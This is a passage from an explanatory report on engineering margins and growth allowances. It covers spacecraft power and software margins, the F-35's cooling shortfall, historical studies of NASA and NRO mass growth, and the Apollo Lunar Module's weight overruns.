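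The power budget misses Goddard's margin requirement only if "estimated power" includes the growth allowance. Without the allowance, the estimate is 735 W and the margin is 26.5 percent, which passes comfortably. Goddard's power formula does not define the term. The rationale for Goddard's resource rules describes the mission-level margin as additional to expected growth, which favours the stricter reading, but a reviewer who sees only a percentage cannot tell which reading a project used.

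The difference is large early in a project. If the 750 W in the earlier example already includes a 10 percent allowance, the load without it is about 682 W, which could grow by 47 percent before reaching 1,000 W.

### Energy and batteries

A spacecraft with a battery can temporarily use more power than its arrays produce, so engineers also budget energy, which is power multiplied by time. Even if the energy budget balances over a whole orbit, the spacecraft can still run short of energy during part of it.

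A spacecraft on a 14-day orbit around Jupiter might have arrays that supply 700 W and a usual load of 500 W, which rises to 1,100 W during a ten-hour flyby of a moon. Over the full orbit, the arrays would supply about 35 percent more energy than the spacecraft uses. But during the flyby, the battery would have to make up a shortfall of 400 W for ten hours, or 4,000 watt-hours. A battery that holds 10,000 watt-hours would fall from full to 60 percent.

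JPL therefore sets a separate margin for the battery's state of charge, and cites Europa Clipper, with its long quiet orbits and short, busy flybys, as a case that needs it. The margin is the gap between the lowest charge the project predicts and the lowest it allows. It must be at least 10 percentage points until the team has tested the battery and measured the loads and their durations, and at least 5 points after that. If the Jupiter spacecraft's battery must stay above 55 percent, its margin is 5 points, which would be too small for a design based on estimates but enough for one based on measurements. Cassini, which orbited Saturn without a battery, needed only the power calculation.

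JPL also requires spare connections. When detailed design begins, a project should have 30 percent more power switches and circuits than it needs, including cables and connector pins. If thermal analysis later shows that a unit needs another heater, engineers can connect it without redesigning the power unit.

### Margins for flight software

The flight computer's processing time and memory can run short too. NASA's software engineering handbook warns that such shortages tend to appear late in development. Goddard sets margins for these resources as percentages of the amount allocated to flight software, and the percentages depend on how the team obtained its figures.

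| Resource | SRR: estimated | PDR: analysed | CDR: analysed or measured | Flight: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor use, working memory and rewritable storage | 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Timing deadlines | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Data interfaces | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Storage that nobody can rewrite in flight | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

Goddard's handbook tells engineers to give more weight to how a figure was obtained than to the milestone, which is similar to the logic behind mass allowances. If a project reuses a lot of code and has measured most of it, its permanent storage can be 80 percent full at the preliminary design review without causing concern. A project with little reused code and many open questions may still need system requirements review margins at the critical design review.

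These margins are much larger than those for mass or power. With a 50 percent margin, processor use can double. JPL requires 75 percent when a project chooses its computer, 60 percent at PDR and 20 percent at launch. The initial 75 percent leaves room for use to quadruple. According to the handbook, JPL starts high because the functions required of unprecedented spacecraft have often grown substantially during development. Because JPL sets the margin this early, the margin can also determine which processor the project buys.

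The last column of Goddard's table contains an allowance for growth after delivery. Most missions outlast their planned lifetimes, and operators send up new software to fix faults or add functions. Goddard keeps 30 percent of processor time and rewritable storage free at launch for these updates. It keeps no read-only storage free, because nothing can be added to it later.

The right margin is a matter of judgement. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center keeps 25 percent of processor time free at launch, Goddard keeps 30 percent, and JPL keeps 20 percent. Goddard has also cut its launch margin for timing deadlines from 30 percent in its 2013 rules to 10 percent. Goddard treats these figures as points at which the software team should discuss the risk, not as hard limits.

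### How the F-35 outgrew its cooling

Air forces keep aircraft for decades and can add hardware as well as software after delivery. The F-35, a fighter built by Lockheed Martin with a single Pratt & Whitney F135 engine, shows what can happen when demand for power and cooling outgrows the original design. Its power and thermal management system takes compressed air, called bleed air, from the engine and uses it to cool electronics such as the radar. The system also provides some of the aircraft's electricity. New electronics need more electricity and give off more heat, which requires more cooling.

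Lockheed Martin decided early in development how much air the F-35's cooling system would need, and Pratt & Whitney designed the engine to supply it. Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, then head of the F-35 programme office, said in written testimony that the specification allocated 15 kW of bleed air extraction to cooling, as quoted in *F-35 Engine Running Too Hot Due To ‘Under-Speccing,’ Upgrade Now Vital*. The engine also had some margin for future growth. A speaker in the Mitchell Institute podcast episode *Tomorrows F 35 Cooling is Key* (2024) put the original requirement at 14 kW.

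That margin was meant for upgrades in service, but demand passed the planned figure before the aircraft's initial development ended. According to GAO's May 2023 report *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, Lockheed Martin discovered in 2008 that the cooling system would need more air than planned, and in 2013 it asked for a change to the engine. By then the engine had completed design and verification, so programme officials decided that a redesign would cost too much and take too long. They kept the engine as it was and accepted faster wear, more maintenance and a shorter life.

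Unlike a rocket at its mass limit, the F135 engine can exceed its specification by running hotter to supply more air. This let the programme keep delivering aircraft, but the engines needed more maintenance later. The programme office told Defense Daily that the air and power taken from the engine for cooling were "nearly double the specification value". As a result, engines were not lasting as long between overhauls as their designers intended.

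The programme added $38 billion to its estimate of the fleet's lifetime cost because of the cooling problem, mostly for engine wear. The estimate covers a planned 77-year life cycle, and most of the added money has not been spent. The increase equals about 3 percent of the $1.3 trillion or more that the programme expected in 2023 to spend on operating and maintaining the fleet.

None of the spacecraft power margins described above would have covered this growth. Even Goddard's largest, 25 percent of available power, lets demand grow by only a third, and the F-35's demand on its engine nearly doubled. A margin of 50 percent, like Goddard's early margin for processor use, would have been just enough. One aircraft is too little evidence for a general rule, but military aircraft resemble flight software in that their users keep adding functions.

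### What Block 4 added

The 2008 shortfall came from in-scope growth, because the aircraft needed the extra air to cool equipment already in its design. The Block 4 modernisation programme then added out-of-scope growth through new weapons, sensors and electronic warfare equipment. According to GAO, Lockheed Martin did not expect to need more cooling when it proposed Block 4. The programme first defined Block 4 as 66 new capabilities, and the list had grown to 80 by 2021.

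In 2023, the programme concluded that it would need a better cooling system by 2029 to support the capabilities it planned to add through 2035. The existing engine could support them, but its life would be much shorter. Improving only the engine would therefore have reduced maintenance costs without providing enough cooling for all the new equipment.

The programme has since cut demand. In September 2025, GAO reported that officials would limit Block 4 to capabilities they could deliver by 2031 that did not depend on the engine and cooling upgrades. They postponed others to later programmes and planned to drop those that no longer met military needs. Spacecraft teams do the same when they remove an instrument to stay within a mass limit, but here the customer gives up equipment it had expected on an aircraft already in service.

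### The engine and cooling upgrades

Pratt & Whitney is developing an Engine Core Upgrade to restore the engine's life and supply more power and air for cooling. The programme office told Defense News (2023) that it was confident the upgrade could "minimize" the $38 billion cost.

The upgrade passed its preliminary design review in May 2024, although the review noted immature test plans and a risk that parts would arrive too late for testing. That September, the programme gave Pratt & Whitney a $1.3 billion contract to reduce such risks. A year later, GAO found that two technologies for making the turbine blades were still at technology readiness level 5. US defence policy suggests reaching level 6 before formal development, and GAO recommends level 7.

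In September 2026, Pratt & Whitney completed another design review of its F135 engine core upgrade. The company says the review confirmed that the design was mature and moved it closer to production (Satam, 2026, *F135 Engine Core Upgrade Completes Risk Reduction Design Review*). It describes the new core as a "drop-in upgrade" that military depots could fit to engines already in service. The programme expected production to start in 2031.

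The cooling upgrade is further behind. In December 2024, Lockheed Martin received $107 million for a two-year study of the options, and the programme planned to choose one in December 2026 and start production in 2033. The capabilities that need the extra cooling are also due in 2033, so GAO saw little or no room for delay. Even on this schedule, production will begin 25 years after Lockheed Martin found the shortfall.

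Collins Aerospace and Honeywell are competing for the work. Collins has finished altitude tests of an 80 kW system, and Lockheed Martin is considering a selection in 2027 (AirPro News, *Collins Aerospace Completes F-35 EPACS Altitude Testing*, 2026). Honeywell, which makes the present system, has offered a 40 kW upgrade with 25 percent more cooling capacity (Singsit, *Honeywell unveils 40kW PTMS upgrade to boost F-35 fleet cooling*, 2026).

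Honeywell's figures imply that the present system supplies 32 kW. If demand is also 32 kW, a 40 kW system leaves room for 25 percent growth and an 80 kW system for 150 percent. The actual room for growth may be smaller, since another GAO report calls the present system "overtasked". The suppliers may also measure capacity differently. Pratt & Whitney and Collins promised twice the present cooling capacity in earlier material that Satam cites. If they were referring to the 80 kW system, the present one would supply 40 kW, and Honeywell's 40 kW upgrade would add no capacity.

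### How much room to leave for later upgrades

The programme must decide whether to size the new system for future equipment or only to fix the current overheating. In Aviation Week's *An Insider’s View Of Options To Fix The F-35’s Cooling Crisis*, Honeywell says this choice could make the difference between a fairly simple upgrade and a much more intrusive modification. Honeywell has an interest in the smaller system, and Collins has an interest in the larger one.

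The aircraft's history is a reason to choose the larger system. Demand outgrew the original allocation before development ended, and Block 4 then added more. If the programme installs a 40 kW system and demand exceeds that in the 2030s, the programme will have to modify the fleet again. But a larger system may take up weight and space that the aircraft needs for something else, and the programme has already worked hard to reduce the weight of the F-35B, the short take-off version. Herbst's warning about sizing aircraft for growth that never comes also applies to cooling.

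The choice depends on a forecast of demand, and in 2023 GAO found that the programme had not fully defined how much power and cooling the aircraft would need for capabilities planned after 2035. Engineers can base a development allowance on records of how similar hardware grew between design and weighing. To set an allowance for growth in service, they have to predict what equipment the customer will want ten or twenty years later, and for the F-35 even the plans for Block 4 changed almost every year.

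## How much do spacecraft grow, and are the allowances large enough?

NASA's science spacecraft have grown in mass by an average of 29 to 43 percent between the start of preliminary design and launch, depending on which missions analysts count. The customary reserve at that stage is 30 percent, which would have been too small for the average mission in most of these samples. Much of this research comes from cost estimators, who need to predict a spacecraft's final mass regardless of why it grows, so their figures include growth from new requirements as well as the growth an allowance is meant to cover.

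### Ten NASA missions

For years, much of a NASA mission's early design data disappeared after launch, when its staff moved to other projects. In December 2003 the agency began recording each mission's technical and cost data at its milestones in a standard document, the Cost Analysis Data Requirement (CADRe). Freaner and colleagues drew mainly on these records to study ten missions, the only ones with complete files at the time. Seven of the ten had won a competition, and NASA had assigned the other three directly to its centres. The ten ranged from CloudSat, an Earth satellite with a single radar, to New Horizons, which carried seven instruments to Pluto.

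The study compared each mission's basic mass and power at the start of preliminary design (Phase B) with the figures at later milestones.

| Average growth since the start of Phase B | PDR | CDR | Launch | Standard deviation at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 19% | 31% | 43% | 19 points |
| Power | 17% | 31% | 42% | 38 points |

More than half of the growth came after the preliminary design review (PDR). Ten missions are a small sample, and the 90 percent confidence interval for average mass growth runs from 33 to 53 percent. Even the low end is above the 30 percent reserve that the study cites as common industry guidance. The interval for power runs from 22 to 62 percent, so the evidence of a shortfall is weaker.

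A project also has to allow for the spread around the average. If mass growth follows a bell curve with this average and standard deviation, a 30 percent reserve is enough for about one mission in four, and covering four in five takes 59 percent. The same coverage for power takes 74 percent. Goddard's current rules allow for 25 percent power growth at the end of Phase A, so a project would also need item allowances of about 14 percent to cover even the average growth.

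The averages also hide large differences between subsystems.

| Subsystem | Smallest mass growth | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 33% | 67% | 155% |
| Structure and mechanisms | 7% | 60% | 142% |
| Thermal control | −11% | 60% | 220% |
| Power | −9% | 53% | 103% |
| Attitude control | −14% | 23% | 58% |
| Propulsion | −69% | 17% | 69% |
| Communications | −43% | 6% | 76% |
| Command and data handling | −37% | 6% | 100% |

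Instruments grew by more than 30 percent even in the best case. Communications and data-handling equipment hardly grew on average, perhaps because missions can often buy it nearly finished. On one mission, however, the data-handling equipment doubled in mass. A flat 30 percent allowance on every subsystem would therefore have been, on average, too much for half of these categories and far too little for the other half.

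### STEREO and the growth before Phase B

These figures exclude any growth before Phase B, which can be large. STEREO is a pair of spacecraft that NASA launched in 2006 to study eruptions from the Sun. Freaner and colleagues compared the satellite that flew with the concept a team of scientists had published in November 1997.

| | 1997 concept | At launch |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, dry | 134 kg | 421 kg |
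| Instruments | 69 kg | 149 kg |
| Total with propellant | 211 kg | 630 kg |
| Average power in orbit | 152 W | 503 W |
| Data storage | 1 gigabit | 8 gigabits |
| Launch vehicle | Taurus | Delta II |
| Development time | 40 months | 70 months |

STEREO's total mass tripled. The study mainly counts growth from the start of Phase B, and none of its ten missions grew by more than 90 percent after that point, so STEREO must have gained roughly half its original mass or more beforehand.

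STEREO also became more capable. It could store eight times as much data and send it to Earth almost five times as fast, and the move to a larger rocket allowed the spacecraft to grow. Growth allowances are not meant to cover changes like these.

Freaner and colleagues then independently estimated the cost of both versions. The cost methods accurately predicted the final cost of $551 million when applied to the satellite as launched. Because the 1997 concept was far too small, the same methods produced a range of costs for it that did not overlap with the range for the finished satellite. The project's own estimate had been $299 million, including a 20 percent reserve.

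### Reconnaissance and military satellites

MacKenzie and Burgess measured growth unit by unit, from contract award to the first launch, on 21 contracts that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) and the US Defense Department had awarded since 1980. Six were new competitive contracts, eleven were follow-on contracts awarded without competition, and four were for demonstration satellites.

It began with 1,218 units, such as batteries and radios, and discarded 550 of them. The largest group of discards, 245 units, did not appear in both the starting and the final design. The remaining 668 therefore exclude parts that designers forgot at the start and parts they later removed. Together, these exclusions could bias the results in either direction.

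Units grew more when a larger share of their design was new. The next table compares the study's figures for units with entirely new designs to the 2006 AIAA standard's allowance for items whose mass is still an estimate. The third column adds the 15 percent margin the standard recommends for the whole satellite.

| Hardware | 2006 allowance | Allowance plus margin | Growth, follow-on | Growth, demonstration | Growth, competed |
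|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics under 5 kg | 30% | 45% | 36% | 40% | 69% |
| Electronics, 5–15 kg | 25% | 40% | 23% | 26% | 43% |
| Electronics over 15 kg | 20% | 35% | 20% | 22% | 36% |
| Structures and mechanisms | 25% | 40% | 46% | 51% | 89% |
| Thermal control | 25% | 40% | 29% | 51% | 75% |
| Batteries | 25% | 40% | 43% | 47% | 82% |
| Solar arrays | 30% | 45% | 43% | 47% | 82% |
| Wiring harness | 60% | 75% | 43% | 47% | 82% |
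| Propulsion | 25% | 40% | 38% | 43% | 73% |

Measured growth exceeds the allowance alone in most rows. It is fairer to compare it with the allowance and margin combined, because the growth includes requirements that customers refined or added later, and MacKenzie and Burgess say the closest equivalent is the allowable mass, which includes the margin. In follow-on contracts, growth exceeds the combined figure only for structures and batteries, and only by a few points. In demonstration satellites, it does so in five of the nine rows. In competed contracts, it does so in every row, although that column is based on only six contracts.

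Batteries, solar arrays and wiring harnesses have identical growth figures throughout, which suggests that the statistical model pooled them. The 60 percent harness allowance may therefore look safe because harnesses were averaged with hardware that grows less.

The two datasets agree fairly well about which hardware to worry about. In both, structures grew far more than most electronics did.

### Larger NASA samples

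Several later studies used the growing collection of CADRe files. *Optimism in early conceptual designs and its effect on cost* (Bitten, Freaner and Emmons, 2010) extended the ten-mission study to twenty missions and again traced part of the cost and schedule growth to designs that had changed substantially between concept and launch. *EoC Study Update to Examine the Cost, Schedule and Technical Changes* (Bitten, Emmons and colleagues, 2018) has the largest sample with mass figures, 25 missions that grew in mass by an average of 33 percent from the start of Phase B.

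Instruments have been studied separately because they are usually the least mature part of a mission. Bitten and Shinn (2014), in *Historical mass, power, schedule, and cost growth for NASA science instruments*, noted that there were few industry guidelines for instrument reserves. In 2013, Elliott and Eric Plumer of NASA headquarters collected records for 46 instruments with data at each main milestone.

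| Growth still to come | First estimate (concept study or SRR) | PDR | CDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 185% | 118% | 33% |
| Upper quartile | 59% | 27% | 11% |
| Average | 38% | 14% | 6% |
| Lower quartile | 3% | −1% | 0% |
| Smallest | −64% | −88% | −19% |

About a quarter of the instruments had stopped growing or were shrinking by PDR, while another quarter grew by 27 percent or more after it. The average growth of 38 percent is well below the 67 percent in the ten-mission study. The averages may differ because the studies covered different missions, or because Freaner and colleagues measured each mission's whole payload, including any instruments added late.

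MacKenzie and Burgess also summarise two studies by NASA's Cost Analysis Division, one of instruments (2012–2013) and one of spacecraft subsystems (2014). From SRR to launch, spacecraft grew by 30 to 50 percent on average and instruments by 30 to 40 percent. The AIAA standard's allowance and margin total 27 percent at SRR.

These samples overlap heavily. EO-1, Swift and STEREO appear both in the ten-mission study and among the older missions that Bitten and colleagues used, and most of the NASA studies draw on the same files. The agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had used different missions.

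### When the growth arrives

A depletion schedule assumes a certain pace of growth. The AIAA standard starts with a combined allowance and margin of 30 percent at ATP and reduces it to 21 percent at PDR and 12 percent at CDR, which leaves 70 and then 40 percent of the original amount. MacKenzie and Burgess compared this schedule with satellite-level records from 15 NRO and Air Force programmes, which partly overlap their 21 contracts. In these programmes, only 48 percent of the growth was still to come at PDR and 25 percent at CDR, and they called the AIAA schedule conservative.

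The result was similar for the ten NASA missions. They had grown by 19 percent at PDR and eventually grew by 43 percent, so 24 of the 43 percentage points, or 56 percent of the total growth, came after PDR. At CDR, 12 points, or 28 percent of the total, were still to come.

For the 25 missions, Bitten and colleagues express growth as a percentage of the estimate at each milestone. The averages are 33 percent from the start of Phase B, 21 percent from PDR and 11 percent from CDR. A spacecraft that starts Phase B at 100 kg and launches at 133 kg would therefore have had a basic mass of about 110 kg at PDR (133 / 1.21) and 120 kg at CDR (133 / 1.11). That leaves 23 of the 33 kg of growth still to come at PDR and 13 kg at CDR. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from averages.

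| Share of total growth still to come | PDR | CDR |
|---|---|---|
| AIAA schedule | 70% | 40% |
| 15 NRO and Air Force programmes | 48% | 25% |
| Ten NASA missions | 56% | 28% |
| 25 NASA missions | 70% | 40% |

The largest NASA sample matches the AIAA schedule exactly, which undercuts the claim that the schedule is cautious.

The starting points also differ. The NRO data measure growth from contract award, and the NASA data measure it from Phase B, which for some of the ten missions meant the system requirements review (SRR). If all were measured from SRR, the AIAA schedule would keep 78 percent of its allowance at PDR and 44 percent at CDR, while the NRO programmes would have 62 and 32 percent of their growth left. Growth in every sample would then occur faster than the AIAA schedule releases its allowance, but only slightly faster in the 25 missions. The schedule is probably cautious,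 but how cautious depends on what a programme means by ATP.

Growth also comes early in the schedule. In the NRO's schedule records, CDR falls 39 percent of the way from contract award to launch, so at the usual pace three quarters of the growth happens in the first two fifths of the programme. Managers who watch only the calendar could easily believe they still had time.

### How much a project needs at the start

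Starting with too small an amount and reducing it slowly have opposite effects, so the next table puts everything in the same units. It shows the average growth still to come as a percentage of the basic mass at each milestone. The bottom row gives the combined allowance and margin that a project must exceed to be rated green in the Air Force table.

| | Start | PDR | CDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten NASA missions | 43% | 20% | 9% |
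| 25 NASA missions | 33% | 21% | 11% |
| 46 NASA instruments | 38% | 14% | 6% |
| Minimum for green | 30% | 21% | 12% |

From PDR onwards, the minimum is about equal to the average growth still to come, or larger. The shortfall is at the start.

Suppose a satellite with a basic mass of 1,000 kg and a limit of 1,300 kg grows like the average of the ten missions. At PDR it weighs 1,190 kg and has 110 kg left, or 9 percent, which is red. By CDR it weighs 1,310 kg and is over its limit. To stay green at every review, it would need a limit of about 1,467 kg, or 47 percent above its first estimate. If it grew like the average of the 25 missions instead, it would need a limit 34 percent above its first estimate.

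Both figures are for an average mission, and many missions do worse. The 30 percent minimum at the start would have covered the growth of fewer than half of the instruments, the 21 percent minimum at PDR fewer than three quarters, and the 12 percent minimum at CDR at least three quarters. MacKenzie and Burgess also concluded that the standard's 15 percent margin is too small for what they call worst-case uncertainties.

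ESA's 44 percent allowance for entirely new equipment comes closest to the growth recorded on past spacecraft. But it is meant for early studies, and spacecraft can grow a lot at that stage, as STEREO did.

### Reasons to doubt the shortfall

None of these studies separates growth within the original scope from growth that the customer asked for. They therefore show that allowance and margin together have often been too small for total growth, but they cannot show whether engineers set the allowances too low for the growth that allowances are meant to cover.

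The sample may also understate growth. CloudSat and Dawn flew with fewer instruments than planned, and EO-1 dropped three technologies, so their launch masses exclude the hardware those teams gave up. All ten missions reached launch, so the sample contains no projects that NASA cancelled. A spacecraft also has to stop growing when it reaches its limit, so recorded growth partly reflects how much room each project had. A tighter limit might have produced less growth and more discarded instruments.

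Some of the disagreement comes from how the percentages are calculated. *The LUVOIR Mission Concept Study Final Report* (2019), which describes a proposed NASA space telescope, takes a 30 percent mass growth allowance from the AIAA standard but calculates it as a share of the expected final mass. The basic mass is then 70 percent of the expected mass, so the design can grow by 43 percent (1 / 0.7 = 1.43), the same as the average growth of the ten missions. By the same calculation, LUVOIR's 40 percent power allowance leaves room for 67 percent growth. A 30 percent mass allowance is therefore about right for the average mission if it is a share of the expected mass, but too small if it is a share of the basic mass.

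The standard has also changed since 2006, so we can't be certain that the hardware comparison applies to the current edition's percentages for individual items. But the Space and Missile Systems Center's 2018 version still uses the whole-satellite totals that MacKenzie and Burgess tested.

### Optimism and assumed reuse

In the NRO data, all-new units on competed contracts generally grew almost twice as much as those on follow-on contracts, which is the best evidence that competition lowers first estimates. To separate the effect of optimism from that of inexperience, a study would need experienced contractors bidding competitively on familiar hardware.

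NASA's own *Life Cycle Cost Growth Study* (Freaner, 2011) listed a "propensity for proposers to be in marketing mode" and low initial masses among the reasons for cost growth on twenty science missions. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) reviewed ten earlier studies and explained that bidders have an incentive to argue that they can do the science as cheaply as possible.

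Members of the council's committee had also seen projects create a cost reserve by cutting the baseline budget to an unrealistic level. The total stayed the same, but the project already needed the money it had moved into the reserve. A team could do this with mass too. Suppose a satellite will weigh 1,200 kg and its limit is 1,300 kg. If the team lists the basic mass as 1,200 kg, the reserve is 100 kg, or 8 percent. If it lists 1,000 kg, the project passes its first review with an apparent reserve of 300 kg, or 30 percent, even though the satellite will need 200 kg of that. Reviewers can't detect this by checking the reserve against a required percentage, because the percentage is calculated from the basic mass.

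Assumed reuse has a similar effect, because a unit that engineers expect to copy gets little or no allowance. Contractors modified most of the 181 NRO units they had planned to reuse, and no more than about a fifth of the 181 ended up lighter. The National Research Council also lists reuse among the causes of cost growth, because projects did not get the savings they had expected from existing hardware and software. This is a reason for caution about the Air Force rule that allows about half the normal margin for a design with mostly unchanged heritage hardware, since at contract award the contractor has only planned to leave that hardware unchanged.

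### Mass growth and cost growth

A 2009 NASA study of 30 missions and more than 100 instruments found little or no correlation between mass growth and cost growth, according to *Findings and Recommendations from Primary References*, an appendix to the National Research Council report. If low mass estimates led to low budgets, the missions that gained the most mass should also have overrun their budgets the most. The report's main text, however, cites the same study as finding that cost growth was more closely linked to increases in spacecraft mass and complexity than to mission type. Both statements can be true if cost growth is weakly linked to mass growth and even more weakly linked to mission type.

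Mass growth and cost growth are likely to be only weakly linked. Late instruments, unstable funding and delayed rockets can all raise cost without adding mass. A project that spends heavily on lighter parts may also show high cost growth and low mass growth.

The timing also differs. By CDR, the ten missions had gone through 72 percent of their mass growth but no more than about a quarter of their cost growth, which averaged 76 percent by launch. Freaner and colleagues suggest that some of the cost growth may have happened earlier but gone unrecognised. In that case, rising mass would be a useful early warning of a budget problem, even if it could not predict the size of the overrun.

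### Proposed remedies

The simplest proposal is to use wider ranges. For structures, Freaner and colleagues suggest a triangular distribution of growth with a low of 21 percent, a middle value of 60 percent and a high of 142 percent, taken from their ten missions. They tried this kind of range on STEREO's design at SRR. The cost model gave a 19 percent chance that the mission would exceed its eventual cost of $551 million when they used a conventional range, from 10 percent lighter to 30 percent heavier, and a 42 percent chance when they used the historical ranges. STEREO was one of the ten missions that supplied those ranges, so the result illustrates the method but does not independently test it.

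Elliott and Plumer offer a formula that works between milestones:

expected final mass = current estimate × [1 + *g* × e^(−*bt*)]

Here *g* is the average growth from the first estimate, *t* measures how mature the estimate is, from 0 at the start to 1 at launch, and *b* sets how quickly growth declines. For the 46 instruments, the fitted curve has *g* = 0.405 and *b* = 2.187, and PDR is at *t* = 0.6. A 50 kg instrument at PDR should end up at 50 × (1 + 0.405 × 0.269), or about 55.4 kg.

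The formula has two weaknesses. The exponential never reaches zero, so it predicts 4.5 percent more growth for an instrument that is already on the launch pad. It also shrinks the whole range of possible growth at one rate. It predicts that an upper quartile of 59 percent at the start will fall to 16 percent by PDR, but the instruments' actual upper quartile at PDR was 27 percent. An estimator who relied on the curve would get the average roughly right but underestimate growth for the instruments that grow most.

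Other remedies are meant to improve the first estimate. Freaner wants proposers to show the actual mass, power, cost and schedule of comparable subsystems on past missions, and independent engineers to check the resources that instruments will need. An earlier NASA study in the National Academies' list recommended evaluating claims of design heritage carefully. These checks address basic mass estimates that are too low from the start, a problem that a larger percentage allowance can only hide.

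Better planning may already have helped. Bitten and colleagues compared eight older missions involving Goddard with eight newer ones that NASA approved after it tightened its rules on cost and schedule estimates.

| Average mass growth still to come | Start of Phase B | PDR | CDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight older Goddard missions | 41% | 29% | 14% |
| Eight newer Goddard missions | 29% | 14% | 6% |

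They credit the new policies for the lower cost and schedule growth and read the mass figures as a sign of more mature designs. The comparison is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Two of the newer missions had not yet launched, so their final masses were estimates that could still have risen. If missions within each group vary as much as the original ten did, a 12-point difference between two groups of eight could easily be due to chance.

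Freaner warned that larger budget reserves would mean fewer missions per year, and that costs would probably soon rise past the new reserves. Mass could also grow past a larger allowance, because designers tend to find uses for spare mass.

Choosing between these remedies requires records that show the reason for each increase in mass. The CADRe files, of which NASA had about 200 by 2013, are snapshots taken at milestones. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's shared database has more frequent records and, where available, includes the share of hardware at each stage of maturity. Because it lists predicted mass separately from basic mass, an analyst can see whether growth stayed within the allowance or used up margin, which none of the studies above could measure. The center also suggested using the data to set allowances for each type of component at each phase. The records would also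 have to identify changes requested by the customer to settle whether the present allowances are too small.

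## What happened in programmes that ran over their weight limits?

The Apollo Lunar Module, the F-35B fighter and NASA's Orion capsule all outgrew their weight limits, and each needed a major redesign. Apollo's service module flew on the same rocket as the Lunar Module but stayed within its limit for nearly all of the three years on record. These cases can show how overruns happen and what consequences they have, but not how common they are.

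A programme over its weight limit can cut weight or functions from the design, raise the limit or accept lower performance. Each of the three overweight programmes did several of these.

### The Apollo Lunar Module

The Lunar Module carried two astronauts from lunar orbit to the Moon's surface and back. It travelled to the Moon with the command module, which housed the crew, and the service module, which held the main engine and its propellant. NASA at first allowed 40,823 kg for everything the Saturn V rocket would send to the Moon, and gave each part a share. Encyclopedia Astronautica's *LM Weight*, a collection of extracts from NASA's chronology, explains that each part also had a target weight below its limit, and that meeting the target would leave room for more fuel.

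The table shows the lander's weight limit and its estimated weight, including propellant. The figures are converted from pounds and come from two sets of NASA records, Apollo Explorer's *Spacecraft weights by Quarter* and *The Apollo Spacecraft*.

| Date | Limit (kg) | Estimated weight (kg) | Room left (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1962 | 11,567 | 9,752 | 1,815 |
| March 1963 | 11,961 | 11,113 | 848 |
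| December 1963 | 12,111 | 13,819 | −1,708 |
| March 1964 | 13,381 | 12,315 | 1,066 |
| December 1964 | 13,381 | 13,236 | 145 |
| June 1965 | 13,381 | 13,972 | −591 |
| September 1965 | 14,515 | 14,420 | 95 |
| December 1965 | 14,606 | 14,333 | 273 |

Grumman, the company that built the lander, started with room for 19 percent growth. The weight estimate rose by 1,361 kg in the next three months, using three quarters of that room, and by September 1963 the lander was over its limit. In early 1964 NASA raised the limit by 1,270 kg, and the estimate fell by about 1,500 kg. It is not clear why the estimate fell so much. One design change that winter, a simpler arrangement of propellant tanks, saved only about 45 kg.

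The lander's weight margin soon ran low again. In late 1964, after reviewing a mock-up of the lander, NASA approved changes that engineers expected to add between 68 and 453 kg. By December only 145 kg of margin was left. Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft office, attributed the growth to recent decisions in favour of safety and redundancy.

Managers who looked only at total weight could miss a problem in one part of the spacecraft. According to Apollo Explorer, Shea told a trade magazine in March 1965 that the Apollo spacecraft had no serious weight problem because it was 454 kg under its goal. He acknowledged that the lander was gaining weight, and that month's records listed it as 387 kg over its own limit.

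In May, Shea persuaded his superiors to raise the lander's limit again, by 1,134 kg according to the quarterly records. About 300 kg of that came from an increase in the load NASA expected the Saturn V to carry, which was now 43,091 kg. The rest matches a cut of 826 kg in the limit for the service module's propellant.

In June one manager warned that the lander would be hard to keep below even the new limit, and in August another wrote that it might become too heavy to carry out its mission. In September Shea set up a Weight Control Board, which he headed, to rule on proposed weight savings.

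### How Grumman lightened the lander

By then Grumman had started two drives to cut weight, according to NASA's official history, *Chariots for Apollo* (Apollo Explorer's online copy). The first, "Scrape", shaved metal off the structure. In the Super Weight Improvement Program, or SWIP, a team of about a dozen specialists questioned the whole design. The engineering design was already 95 percent complete, so they had to go back through approved drawings. One change replaced rigid heat shields with thin foil blankets, which saved 50 kg and gave the lander its gold wrapping.

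NASA also refused small additions. It rejected a 4.5 kg link for sending data to the lander's computer, and it cancelled a plan to transfer water from the other modules when the weight penalty turned out to be 5.4 kg, three times Grumman's estimate.

The official history credits the two drives with removing 1,100 kg by the end of 1965. The lander's estimated weight still rose by 361 kg between June and December, so other changes must have added more than 1,400 kg, unless Grumman's total included weight it had expected to add but never did. By April 1966 the lander was 495 kg under its limit.

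According to Heineman and Livingston, the lander's mass grew during development by more than 20 percent without propellant and more than 50 percent with it. Extra propellant made up a substantial part of the increase.

### What the weight drives did to the structure

The lighter parts were slow and expensive to make and easy to damage. Arnold Whitaker recalled a management meeting where a man from manufacturing emptied out a box of intricate, very thin machined fittings to show why everything was late.

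In *Apollo Experience Report*, a NASA review of the lander's structure, Weiss (1973) traced several problems to the effort to save weight. Some descent-stage panels were only 0.15 mm thick and cracked in vibration tests. Engineers first reinforced them with fibreglass, which was heavy, and then redesigned them to be at least 0.38 mm thick, or 0.51 mm on the top deck. They later thinned the panels again to save weight, but only to 0.30 and 0.38 mm, and these passed their tests.

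Individual trimming also produced many parts that looked the same but differed slightly in thickness. Inspectors found that workers had swapped some of them. A review identified about 2,700 parts that workers could mix up, and for about 260 of these a swap would have left the structure below its required factor of safety. Inspectors then had to check those parts on every lander. Weiss notes that engineers could have shaped the parts so that each fitted only in its own place, but this would have added weight.

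The lander also had a problem with stress corrosion, in which metal under constant tension slowly cracks. An inspection of 264 of its struts found cracks in 23. The weight limit was partly responsible because it restricted Grumman's choice of materials. For struts it had not yet assembled, the company switched to a heavier alloy that resisted cracking, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. But the lander's weight drives cannot explain all of the problem, since Johnson (1973), in another NASA report, called stress corrosion the most common cause of structural-material failures in the whole Apollo programme.

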